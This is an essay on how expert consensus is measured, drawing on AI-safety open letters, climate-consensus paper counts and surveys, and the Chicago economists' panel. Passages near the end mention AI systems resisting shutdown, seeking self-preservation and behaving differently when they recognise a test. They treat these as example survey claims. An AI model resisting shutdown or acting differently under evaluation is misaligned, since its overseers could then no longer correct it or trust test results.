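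The list of signers is a nearly worthless measure of what alignment researchers think of Anthropic. Some signers are alignment researchers, including Stephen Casper, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. Many more are mathematicians, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners, and others include several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Anyone could sign by filling in a form and confirming by email, so there is no defined population from which to calculate a rate of agreement.

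Amodei and Hendrycks both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction, as did the law professor Laurence Tribe, the AI researcher Igor Babuschkin and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. In 2026 all of them except Amodei signed the center's statement calling his company, Anthropic, unsafe. Some may have changed their minds about Anthropic in the three and a half years between the two. But the 2023 sentence didn't commit them to any view about which companies could be trusted, or whether anyone should be building such systems.

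### Why people signed the pause letter

The lower bound assumes that signers accept what they sign. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), checked this for the 2023 pause letter, which had gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, plus nearly all the early signers with MIT connections. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, some through a short online form, and they interviewed 21 people.

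Almost nobody had signed hoping for a six-month pause, and several signers thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University rejected both the request and the reasons for it. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

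These signatories wanted the letter to draw attention. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would achieve nothing by themselves. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction, and he would have done a lot to persuade even one more person to take it seriously.

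Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, or at least with too little restraint. The letter therefore reflected a real agreement, but a much vaguer one than its text suggests.

The study is a course paper with a small sample, and it gives few counts. Signers with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves than those without. The study shows that some experts sign letters they largely reject, but not how often. Even so, it weakens the lower bound on belief that signatures provide. If only a fraction q of the S signers in a group of N people believe a claim in the text, the lower bound is qS/N. If half of Anthropic's 533 signers doubted that AI progress could outrun human control, the bound for that claim would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

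### The Oregon Petition

A climate petition shows the risk of citing large signature counts in public debate. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began circulating a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Signers declared that there was no convincing scientific evidence that these gases would cause "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere. The organisers eventually collected more than 31,000 American signatures, and opponents of climate policy have cited the total ever since as proof that scientists are divided.

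Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field, which the organisers took to include engineering and medicine, could sign. More than ten million Americans would have met that standard, so about 0.3 percent of those eligible signed. The organisers listed 39 of the signers as climatologists. Surveys of climate scientists have found that large majorities think humans are warming the planet.

*Scientific American* followed up a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field. Of the 26 it could identify, 11 still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not reply. As with the pause letter, signatures were a poor guide to what the signers thought when asked.

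The word "catastrophic" also affected who could sign. A scientist who believed that humans were warming the planet but doubted that the result would be a catastrophe could sign in good conscience. It would be wrong to count that scientist as denying human influence on the climate. People make the same error in the other direction when they count signers of the statement on extinction as predicting disaster.

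The organisers of the Oregon petition collected 31,000 signatures for a position that few specialists held. The comparison with the AI letters is limited, because the signers at the top of those letters are far better qualified. But in a large enough population, a determined campaign can collect thousands of signatures for almost any position, so even a large count should be compared with the number of people who could have signed.

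### Letters as a way to coordinate

Organisers of open letters could fairly reply that they were never trying to run a poll. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* page that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

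Named signatures matter when people will act only if others do. Suppose that engineers at three rival companies would all like the option of slowing down, but none of them proposes it because each assumes the other two companies would never agree. A list of signatories that includes senior people from all three can correct that assumption, even if only 5 percent of staff sign. An anonymous survey might show that 60 percent of staff are in favor, but it could not show an engineer at Anthropic that OpenAI's chief scientist is one of them.

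Letters can also make an awkward opinion safer to express, because a researcher who talks about extinction is less likely to look foolish once hundreds of others have done so. The Center for AI Safety gave this as a purpose of its 2023 statement, explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

Encouraging others is a good reason to publish an open letter, but it is also a good reason not to treat the letter as a poll. Struckman and Kupiec describe how the Future of Life Institute collected hundreds of signatures from prominent people in the weeks before it published the pause letter. That is a sensible way to encourage others, but a pollster who showed respondents a list of famous people who had already answered "yes" would ruin the survey.

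Making one opinion safe to express can also make the opposite opinion harder to express. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies after it appeared. An employee who thought the request was a mistake would have had to contradict a chief executive and several hundred colleagues. Journalists have also reported that staff at AI companies sometimes say one thing in private and another in public. The lack of a counter-petition is therefore weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

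Organisers sometimes encourage people to read their letters as measurements. The 2026 employee letter displayed its number of signatories at the top of the page, and the Center for AI Safety wrote of a "growing number of experts" who take severe risks seriously. The number of such experts may well have been growing, but a list of signatures would grow even if it weren't, because new people can sign at any time and few ask to be removed.

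An open letter can show that serious people hold a view, even when the share of experts who agree is unknown. Before 2023, someone could dismiss worry about extinction from AI as the preoccupation of people who did not understand the technology. That was no longer reasonable once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement warning of that risk, whatever the other tens of thousands of AI researchers believed.

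## How climate scientists measured their consensus

Twenty years ago, climate researchers needed to find out what share of specialists agreed on a disputed claim, as AI alignment researchers do now. The IPCC and several scientific academies had concluded that human activity was warming the planet, while opponents of climate policy cited the thousands of names on the Oregon Petition. Researchers counted published papers and surveyed scientists, and critics then examined nearly every step. The mistakes these critics found are as useful to anyone measuring agreement about AI as the famous result that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.

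### Counting papers

In her 2004 paper *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts of scientific papers from a database search covering 1993 to 2003. She judged that 75 percent accepted human-caused warming, explicitly or implicitly, and that 25 percent, which dealt with research methods or ancient climates, took no position. None rejected human-caused warming. If the abstracts were a random sample, finding no rejections would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 300 papers rejected the claim.

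Science misprinted Oreskes's search term as "climate change". Seven weeks later, the journal's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) changed it to "global climate change", which returns far fewer papers. A bigger problem was that Oreskes assumed anyone who studies the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accepts that humans are causing it. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated 894 papers from almost the same search without that assumption in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Of these papers, 28 percent endorsed the claim that humans are causing climate change and 72 percent took no position. Like Oreskes, they found no rejections.

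Those 894 papers were a small part of their study. John Cook ran Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, and volunteers from the site rated the papers. The team searched articles from 1991 to 2011 for "global warming" or "global climate change" and got 12,465 results. After they removed papers that were not peer-reviewed, were unrelated to climate or lacked an abstract, 11,944 remained.

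Raters saw only each paper's title and abstract, and rated the paper from 1 to 7. Level 1 papers named humans as the main cause of recent warming. Level 2 papers treated human-caused warming as a fact without saying how much of the warming humans had caused. Level 3 papers only implied that humans were causing warming, for example by calling carbon storage in soil important for limiting climate change. Level 4 papers took no position. Levels 5 to 7 were for papers that rejected human-caused warming, first by implication, then explicitly, and finally by attributing less than half of the warming to humans.

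Two people rated each abstract separately, and they disagreed on the endorsement level for a third of the abstracts. After they compared their reasons, they still disagreed on 16 percent, and another person settled those.

### How 32.6 percent became 97 percent

The raters put 3,896 abstracts (32.6 percent) in the three endorsing levels and 78 (0.7 percent) in the three rejecting ones. That left 7,970 in the middle. The team reread a random 1,000 of these and found five whose authors called the cause of warming uncertain. They scaled this up to an estimated 40 uncertain abstracts (0.3 percent), leaving 7,930 (66.4 percent) with no position. Then they divided the endorsements by the number of abstracts that took any position:

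3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1 percent

The estimate of 40 is based on only five abstracts, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 93. Across that range, the result varies only from 97.7 to 95.8 percent. Counting the same abstracts with a different denominator changes the result far more.

| Rule for counting agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every abstract that neither rejects the claim nor calls it uncertain | 11,826 / 11,944 | 99.0% |
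| Endorsements, among abstracts that take a position | 3,896 / 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Endorsements, among all abstracts | 3,896 / 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Statements that humans are the main cause, among all abstracts | 64 / 11,944 | 0.5% |

The right rule depends on why authors stay silent. Oreskes argues that scientists write about what they still dispute and seldom restate what everyone accepts. Hardly any geologists now declare support for plate tectonics in their abstracts, so under the third rule there would be no consensus on plate tectonics either.

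But leaving out the silent papers also involves an assumption. Suppose a fraction a of authors accept a claim, that a fraction p of those who accept it say so in their abstracts, and that a fraction q of those who doubt it say so. The count will then show

measured agreement = ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

This equals the true figure a only when p and q are equal. If true agreement were 80 percent, authors who accepted human-caused warming would have had to be about eight times as likely to state their view as authors who doubted it to produce a measured 97 percent. Some doubters may well have kept quiet to get published, but an eightfold difference is hard to believe, because a scientist who could overturn the main explanation of global warming would have a strong reason to say so in the abstract.

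To check the papers whose abstracts took no position, Cook and his co-authors also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the full text. About 14 percent replied, and 1,189 authors rated 2,142 papers. They rated 62.7 percent of the papers as endorsing the claim that humans are causing warming, 1.8 percent as rejecting it and 35.5 percent as taking no position. Among the papers that took a position, 97.2 percent endorsed the claim. By the same ratings, more than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position endorsed the claim in the full text.

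Abstracts that stated no position also left out some dissent. The volunteers had found 12 rejections among these 2,142 papers, whereas the authors reported 39. For this set, the abstracts alone would have given 98.5 percent agreement, slightly more than the authors' ratings did. The two methods still agree closely, but 14 percent of the authors replied, and they may differ from those who didn't.

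### Which criticisms hold

The best objection, made by the economist Richard Tol in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), is that most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or about policy. An expert on carbon taxes may accept human-caused warming but has usually done no research on what causes it. Of the 3,896 endorsements, 3,147 came from papers of this kind. Among papers on methods and past climates, 749 endorsed the claim and 58 rejected it, which is 92.8 percent agreement.

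Tol is right that the 97 percent largely reflects the confidence of researchers in neighbouring subjects. His 92.8 percent is also an imperfect measure of the specialists' view, because "methods" included work such as estimating the thickness of polar ice. But it does show that dissent was concentrated in the papers closest to the question, which can't be seen from the 97 percent alone.

Tol also calculated, wrongly, that the true figure should be 91 percent. He estimated that 6.7 percent of the final ratings were errors, then assumed that corrections would move abstracts between levels in the same pattern whatever level they started from. Because so many abstracts had no position, this assumption turned nearly 300 of them into rejections. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that when raters had disagreed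 about a "no position" abstract, only 1.8 percent of cases had ended as a rejection. With the observed pattern, the result stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1 percent. Tol himself had written that he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

The complaint about the raters is harder to dismiss. Twelve volunteers did over 97 percent of the work, averaging 1,922 abstracts each, and they came from a website with a firm view on the question. Tol found that the average rating drifted during the project. The 2014 reply showed that this came from changes in the share of "no position" papers, and that the share of endorsements among papers with a position didn't drift. But Cook's team kept the raters anonymous, so outsiders could not test whether some were more lenient than others. Tol raised this again in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic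 global warming’* (2016).

An earlier count shows how much the results can depend on the raters. Klaus-Martin Schulte examined 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 and judged that 6 percent rejected the consensus, including six explicit rejections. Cook's volunteers rated 529 papers from a nearly identical search and found no explicit rejections. Scientists' ratings of their own papers are therefore the most important part of the 2013 study, because they don't depend on the volunteers' judgment.

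Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, got a very different number, 0.3 percent. They defined the consensus as the claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. Only the 64 abstracts at level 1 stated anything like this. Legates and colleagues accepted 41 of them and divided by all 11,944 abstracts. They had a fair point about the definition, since levels 2 and 3 would include an author who thought humans had caused a third of the warming. But their denominator makes the result meaningless, because by the same rule fewer than 0.1 percent of abstracts stated that humans had caused less than half of the warming.

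A fairer test of the stronger claim, that humans caused most of the warming, uses only papers that quantify the human share. Skeptical Science reported that 65 of 75 such abstracts (87 percent) supported the claim, as did 228 of 237 papers rated by their own authors (96 percent). Both are large majorities, but the sample of abstracts is small and its result is well below 97 percent.

People who repeated the result were less careful than the researchers. The day after publication, Barack Obama's Twitter account said that 97 percent of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". The study counted papers rather than scientists, and its raters did not record whether anyone thought climate change was dangerous.

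### From 97 to 99 percent

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise on papers from 2012 to 2020. They also searched for "climate change" without "global", which produced 88,125 papers, and rated a random 3,000. They removed 282 that weren't about climate science. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical.

"Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific ..." (2021) reported 99.85 percent agreement by counting every paper that didn't object as part of the consensus. The researchers reasoned that people who doubted human-caused climate change would hardly publish study after study of its effects without raising the question of cause. Under Cook's 2013 rule, which leaves out papers that take no position, 845 of 849 papers agreed, or 99.5 percent. Only about 31 percent of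 all the papers endorsed the claim, almost the same share as in 2013, so the rise in agreement reflects fewer objections rather than more endorsements.

They also searched specifically for dissent. They took words that predicted scepticism, such as "cosmic" and "rays", from the sceptical papers in Cook's study and used them to rank all 88,125 papers. They read the top 1,000 and found 28 sceptical papers, 12 of them in the first 50. Cook's narrower search terms would have missed most of these, which confirms part of Tol's complaint about the search, but there were so few that omitting them hardly affects the percentage.

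### Asking the scientists

With a survey, researchers don't have to guess what an author thinks from an abstract, but they must decide whom to ask and how to word the claim. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to answer a two-minute online questionnaire, and 3,146 completed it. In 2009 they reported that 82 percent thought human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Among climate scientists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97.4 percent) thought so.

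Doran and Zimmerman chose their group of 77 by specialty and publications, not by opinion. Critics have mocked the small number, but few Earth scientists are climatologists. With 77 answers, chance alone leaves a range of about 91 to 99.7 percent agreement, which is still overwhelming. The question's wording is a more serious weakness, because someone who thought humans had caused a quarter of the warming could also have answered yes.

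In *Consensus on consensus*, Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016) compared this survey with the other main studies and gave three reasons why their results differed: who counted as an expert, what claim counted as the consensus, and how researchers treated people or papers that took no position.

The level of agreement a survey finds depends on the claim it tests, as a survey of American Meteorological Society members by Neil Stenhouse and colleagues shows. Among the climate specialists, 78 percent thought the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused. The figure rises to 88 percent if it includes those who blamed humans and nature equally, and to 93 percent if it also includes those who saw at least some human contribution. In a 2008 survey by Dennis Bray, 36 percent of participants took "climate change" to mean any change in climate at any time, for any reason. Earlier surveys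 in that series hadn't specified a period either, which helps explain why they found only 40 percent agreement in 1996 and 53 percent in 2003.

In 2012, Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked a more exact question and sought out public critics of mainstream climate science to include in their survey. Of the 1,461 people who gave a definite answer, 84 percent attributed more than half of the warming since the mid-twentieth century to greenhouse gases from human activity. Among those with more than ten climate papers, the figure was 89 percent. But 1,868 people took part, and counting those without a definite answer as not agreeing lowers the 84 percent to about 66 percent, so the choice of denominator affects survey results too.

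William Anderegg and his co-authors classified 1,372 climate researchers without surveying them. The researchers had all signed public statements about climate change or helped write the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science, and the study sorted them by whether they were convinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming. About two-thirds were convinced overall, compared with 97 to 98 percent of the 200 who had published most on climate. The Journalist's Resource notes that 80 percent of the unconvinced had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with under 10 percent of the convinced.

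Of the IPCC report's 619 contributors, 117 had also signed a statement supporting action on climate change and one had signed a sceptical statement. The study assumed that the other 500 or so were convinced because they had helped write the report. In a later commentary, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues replied that the results were similar without this assumption. They also acknowledged that the study could not represent the views of scientists who had never taken a public position.

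### Does expertise select for the answer?

In most of these studies, agreement rises with specialisation. The questions differed between surveys, so the figures in this table are best compared within each row.

| People surveyed | Published | Everyone who answered | Climate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of two US scientific societies | 1991 | 66% | 67% of 97 |
| Earth scientists | 2009 | 82% | 97% of 77 |
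| Climate researchers and public critics | 2014 | 84% | 89% of 623 |
| Scientists at large US universities | 2015 | 92% | 97% of 306 |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science | 2015 | 87% | 93% of 132 |

The natural explanation is that people who know the evidence best find it convincing. The 1991 survey fits this, since specialists were no more convinced than their colleagues when the evidence was much weaker. But Tol argued that researchers who believe in human-caused climate change are more likely to study its effects, and that papers doubting it are harder to publish. If so, defining expertise by publications would partly select people for their opinions.

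Selection also affects expert opinion in other fields. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, roughly 70 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards believing in God, compared with about 15 percent of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments better, but few atheists find the figure troubling, because people who already believe in God are much more likely to take up the subject.

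Some critics wanted to count only scientists who study the causes of warming. Anderegg and his co-authors replied that this would leave almost no unconvinced researchers. That means the result doesn't depend on a loose definition of expertise, but it doesn't rule out selection, which could be strongest in the narrowest group. They also noted that their publication counts included journals open to sceptical work, and that nobody had produced evidence that such work was systematically suppressed.

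Scientists outside the specialty provide a better answer to the concern about selection. In 2021 Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the 2009 survey with a stricter question, asking whether the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. About 91 percent of the 2,780 Earth scientists who replied thought so, compared with 98.7 percent of 153 confirmed climate experts and all of the experts who had published at least 20 climate papers in five years. People don't become geochemists or palaeontologists because of their views on carbon dioxide, so selection can't explain the 91 percent, though it might explain some of the gap between 91 and 98.7 percent.

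### Why the climate result is convincing

The researchers measured agreement with one fairly simple claim about the past. They varied the wording, sometimes too much, but nearly always asked whether humans had warmed the planet or caused most of the warming. They didn't ask respondents to accept a forecast, a policy and a view of the danger all at once.

The studies also used methods with different weaknesses. Abstracts leave out much of what authors think, few authors rated their own papers, and public statements miss people who prefer not to sign them. An error in one method would not automatically appear in the others. But the studies were less independent than a list of them suggests. Anderegg and Verheggen drew on the same public list of scientists, Lynas and his co-authors reused Cook's rating levels, and the 2016 synthesis defended its authors' own earlier studies.

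Most importantly, scientists had several independent kinds of physical evidence. Laboratory measurements in the nineteenth century showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The isotopes of carbon in the air show that much of the added carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as greenhouse gases should cause, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Miller requires this variety of evidence before treating agreement as a sign of knowledge. Oreskes accepted that a consensus can be wrong, and looked to the evidence to judge whether the climate consensus was.

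### Would a paper count work for alignment?

Suppose a team rates 2,000 AI alignment papers on the claim that advanced AI will tend to seek self-preservation. Of these, 1,600 introduce a training method or a test and take no position, 300 mention the claim in passing as a reason for the work, 60 present evidence or arguments for it, and 40 argue against it. Cook's rule gives 360 out of 400, or 90 percent agreement. Counting only the 100 papers that examine the question gives 60 percent, and treating silence as agreement, as Lynas and his co-authors did, gives 98 percent.

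These numbers are invented, but silent papers would be a real problem. Climate researchers could argue that silent papers reflected a settled question. In alignment, authors may be silent because they have no opinion, the claim doesn't affect their method, or they consider it too speculative to discuss in a journal. If silence counted as agreement, the field would have a consensus on almost any claim that few people bother to dispute.

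The 300 passing mentions would also be a problem, because many might only repeat earlier papers, as Greenberg found in his study of the muscle disease. Cook's volunteers rated three-quarters of their endorsements as "implicit". The same approach in alignment would often count a working assumption as a belief.

Alignment researchers also do much of their arguing on online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which journal databases don't cover, so a search restricted to journals would miss important arguments on both sides. Including forum posts would bring in many people who aren't researchers, and would let one person with 200 posts outweigh fifty who each wrote a single paper. Counting authors rather than papers and posts would prevent that imbalance, but it changes the result. In Cook's study it raised agreement from 97.1 to 98.4 percent, because endorsing papers had more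 authors on average than rejecting ones.

Claims about future AI are also difficult to rate. Climate papers could report warming that had already happened, but an alignment paper is more likely to warn that advanced systems "may" or "could" resist shutdown. The rating scale would need separate levels for possible, likely and nearly certain, and many abstracts would not contain enough information for raters to choose between them.

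AI models could now rate thousands of full papers cheaply, so volunteers would not each have to read 1,900 abstracts. The models' ratings might not be more accurate, though, and using several models would provide less of a check than it seems, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Someone would still have to compare the models' ratings with the authors' ratings of their own papers.

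A paper count is better suited to claims about existing systems, such as the claim that some current models behave differently when they recognise a test, because researchers can test these claims and report the results in their abstracts. The keyword search for sceptical papers would also help find objections that textbooks omit. For claims about future AI, the most useful step to copy from Cook's study is emailing the authors, because researchers who took no position in their papers may still give one when asked.

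## Standing panels of economists and AI experts

Standing panels are one way to get answers from researchers whose papers take no position. Organisers recruit a fixed group of experts and ask them about new claims every few weeks. Economists have run the best-known panel of this kind since the early 2010s, and AI forecasters have recently built a similar one.

### How the Chicago panel works

The economists' panel belongs to the University of Chicago's business school and began under the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), now the Clark Center for Global Markets. The organisers invite senior professors from the most prestigious American universities and deliberately include Democrats, Republicans and independents, as well as older and younger scholars. In its early years the panel had 41 members, drawn about equally from the seven top-ranked departments (Gordon and Dahl, *Views among Economists*,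 2013).

For each poll, the organisers write a statement about an economic question of current interest. They usually send a draft to the panelists, who can point out vague wording before the vote. Each panelist then chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or declines to give an opinion. Panelists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment.

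The centre publishes every answer under the panelist's name. One statement from April 2015 was that the Federal Reserve should not raise interest rates until inflation was clearly rising. *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015*, by elidourado, shows that Daron Acemoglu of MIT disagreed with a confidence of 5, because he worried that long periods of very low rates encourage the wrong kind of risk-taking.

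The center now polls more than 80 economists on separate American and European panels. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, statements since September 2022 have used only two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behavior in question, while a "measurable" one only needs a clear direction.

### Weighting by confidence

The centre reports each result twice, first counting all panelists equally and then weighting them by confidence. The weighted share who agree is the total confidence of those who agree, divided by the total confidence of everyone who answered.

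Weighting answers by confidence can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose 18 of 40 panelists agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 8, and the other 22 disagree, each with a confidence of 4. The unweighted share who agree is 45 percent. The weighted share is (18 × 8) / (18 × 8 + 22 × 4) = 144/232, or 62 percent.

Weighting answers by confidence makes sense if confident panelists know more, and to some extent they do. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in a statement's subject rated their confidence about 0.7 points higher than otherwise similar colleagues, against an average of 6.1. But panelists with doctorates from Chicago rated theirs 1.5 points higher than panelists with doctorates from Berkeley. Having a Chicago doctorate rather than a Berkeley one therefore raises a panelist's weight about twice as much as specializing in the subject does. Publishing only the weighted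 figure would be a mistake.

### How far the panelists disagree

Gordon and Dahl analysed panelists' answers to 80 statements up to October 2012. Only 6 percent of answers contradicted the side that most panelists took, and on 32 of the statements nobody contradicted it.

These figures make agreement look stronger than it was, because "uncertain" never counts as disagreement. On whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least one percentage point to growth in 2012, 54 percent disagreed, 41 percent were uncertain and nobody agreed. Gordon and Dahl first treat this as a consensus. They also give a stricter measure that counts "uncertain" as a separate answer, by which 30 percent of answers differed from the most common one.

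With so many uncertain answers, the choice of denominator matters as much as it did in the climate studies. On one statement about whether efficiency or government support explains the size of large banks, 18 percent of the panel agreed and 77 percent were uncertain or had no opinion. Among those who took a side, 78 percent agreed. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, a later British comparison, avoids this problem by reporting separately how many people have an opinion and how many of those agree.

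The best predictor of agreement was the amount of published research. The share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower for statements with a large literature than for statements with none, and the share of contradictions was about 8 points lower. Economists disagreed most about whether fracking for natural gas would significantly boost American exports, which they had hardly studied. Most claims about how future AI systems will behave are more like the fracking statement than like well-studied questions such as free trade, so alignment researchers will probably disagree about them.

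Gordon and Dahl also tested whether the panelists divided into schools of thought. They compared all 820 pairs of panelists and found that two people from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, agreed no more than other pairs did. Economists have long joked about a divide between conservative departments such as Chicago and more liberal ones such as Harvard and Berkeley, but if it were real, colleagues should have given more similar answers. Pairs who had worked in Washington for the same party tended to agree, but pairs who had worked for opposite parties were no more likely than others to disagree.

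Another test used statements on which a believer in free markets would be expected to disagree with someone worried about inequality or market failure. If there had been two camps, panelists would have consistently given one side's answer. Instead, the answers were distributed about as expected if everyone had drawn from the same set of probabilities. The panelists did differ as individuals, and a few were unusually willing to dissent, but they didn't form blocs.

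This is good evidence that the panel isn't divided into camps. It is weaker evidence about the profession as a whole, because 41 people from seven departments are a small and unusual sample.

### What happened to the minimum wage

Surveys of the wider profession predate the panel. In the 1970s J. R. Kearl and colleagues asked a few hundred American economists about 30 propositions, and published the answers in 1979 as *A Confusion of Economists?* The economists agreed more than the title suggests. About 97 percent accepted, at least with provisos, that tariffs and import quotas reduce economic welfare. Agreement was weaker on inflation, unemployment and what governments should do. Other economists have repeated the survey about once a decade. The latest round surveyed members of the American Economic Association in 2020 and 2021. Doris Geide-Stevenson and Álvaro La Parra-Pérez found that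 agreement had grown on many propositions, especially about government spending and the distribution of income.

By contrast, economists became less likely to agree that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The textbook argument for this claim is that employers in a competitive market hire people until one more worker would bring in less than the wage. If the law then raises the wage, some workers will cost more than they bring in, and employers will hire fewer of them. In the 1979 survey, 90 percent of economists agreed with the claim, at least with provisos. That fell to 79 percent by 1990 and just under three-quarters by 2000.

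One reason was new evidence from New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992 while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Other economists disputed their data, and the argument continues. The result is also consistent with economic theory. An employer with few competitors can keep wages low by hiring fewer people than it would in a competitive market, and a legal minimum can then raise both pay and employment, up to a point.

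In February 2013 the Chicago panel considered a rise in the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour. When asked whether the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34 percent of the panelists agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. In the same poll, 47 percent thought the rise would be a desirable policy and 11 percent thought it would not. So at least two-thirds of the panelists who expected jobs to be harder to find did not oppose the rise. Inferring the panelists' predictions from their policy views, or the reverse, would have produced many errors.

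The fall from 90 percent to 34 percent exaggerates the change in opinion. A minimum wage that put a few hundred teenagers out of work would make the 1979 statement true, whereas the 2013 statement required a noticeable effect. The two polls also asked different people. The decline between 1979 and 2000 is better evidence that opinion shifted, since it came from repeated surveys of the wider profession. Still, a student who learned the textbook prediction in 2013 would not have known that leading economists were evenly split on a version of it.

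### Experts and the public

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) put 19 of the panel's questions to samples of about 1,000 American households. The share of panelists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public who did by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap tended to be widest where economists agreed most. For example, 93 percent of panelists but only 23 percent of the public thought that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy standards for cars. On school vouchers, which split the economists, the two groups were only five points apart.

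Part of the gap may come from the wording, because Sapienza and Zingales simplified the questions for the public. Telling people what the experts thought did little to close the gap. When interviewers first said that nearly all economic experts favored the carbon tax, agreement rose from 23 to 26 percent. When they first said that experts think stock prices are hard to predict, agreement fell from 55 to 42 percent.

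Sapienza and Zingales suspect that economists also read statements more literally than the public does. Among panelists, 92 percent agreed that the 2009 stimulus bill had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent thought its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46 percent agreed with the first statement and 43 percent with the second. Read literally, the first statement would be true even if the $800 billion had created only one job. Someone who published only the first result could leave readers believing that nine in ten economists thought the stimulus was worth the money.

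The same thing could easily happen with AI. An alignment researcher might agree that "AI systems can resist being shut down" because a few models have done so in a laboratory, and a newspaper reader might take this as a prediction that we will lose control of them.

### Objections to the panel

The most common complaint is that the panel is too elite. The organisers could answer that governments want to hear from leading economists rather than average ones, and that Gordon and Dahl found no differences between departments, though all of those departments are at the top of the profession. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, Bet On It's sarcastic reply to Gordon and Dahl, cites a broader survey in which 49.3 percent of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. On many of that survey's 17 questions, professors who voted Democratic gave very different answers from those who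 voted Republican. Gordon and Dahl could have missed such a divide because they had no voting records and relied instead on panelists' work for a party in Washington and on patterns in the answers.

Critics also suspect the organisers of choosing questions that will produce agreement. Some of the early statements followed directly from undergraduate price theory, and panelists rarely contradicted one another on those. Letting panelists comment on drafts helps by removing disagreements that come only from vague wording, but it may remove a few real ones as well. I doubt that the organisers rig the selection, because they want topical questions, and politicians seldom fight over what everyone accepts. Still, the 6 percent figure is an average over the 80 statements they chose, and other statements could have given a different average. A result for one statement is much easier to interpret than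 a claim that economists agree in general.

A third worry is that economists are more cautious when their names appear beside their answers. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that panelists may treat a poll like an exam and give the answer that the literature supports instead of their own advice. This is plausible, but nobody can say how large the effect is because the panel has no anonymous version. But publishing names also lets readers see whether the specialists agree with the rest, and a professor who has to defend an answer may think harder about it. Alignment researchers at AI companies would take a greater risk than tenured professors by answering under their own names, because some of the claims concern their employer's products.

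### When the author's name changes the answer

Names can affect answers in another way. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran an online experiment that asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Without telling participants, they chose the name attached to each statement at random. Some participants saw a mainstream economist's name, others saw the name of a less mainstream figure with a different ideology, and a third group saw no name.

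Participants agreed significantly less with a statement when it was attributed to the less mainstream name, even though the words were identical. Yet 82 percent said that one should judge a statement only by its content, according to the passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased, who'd have thought it?* (2019).

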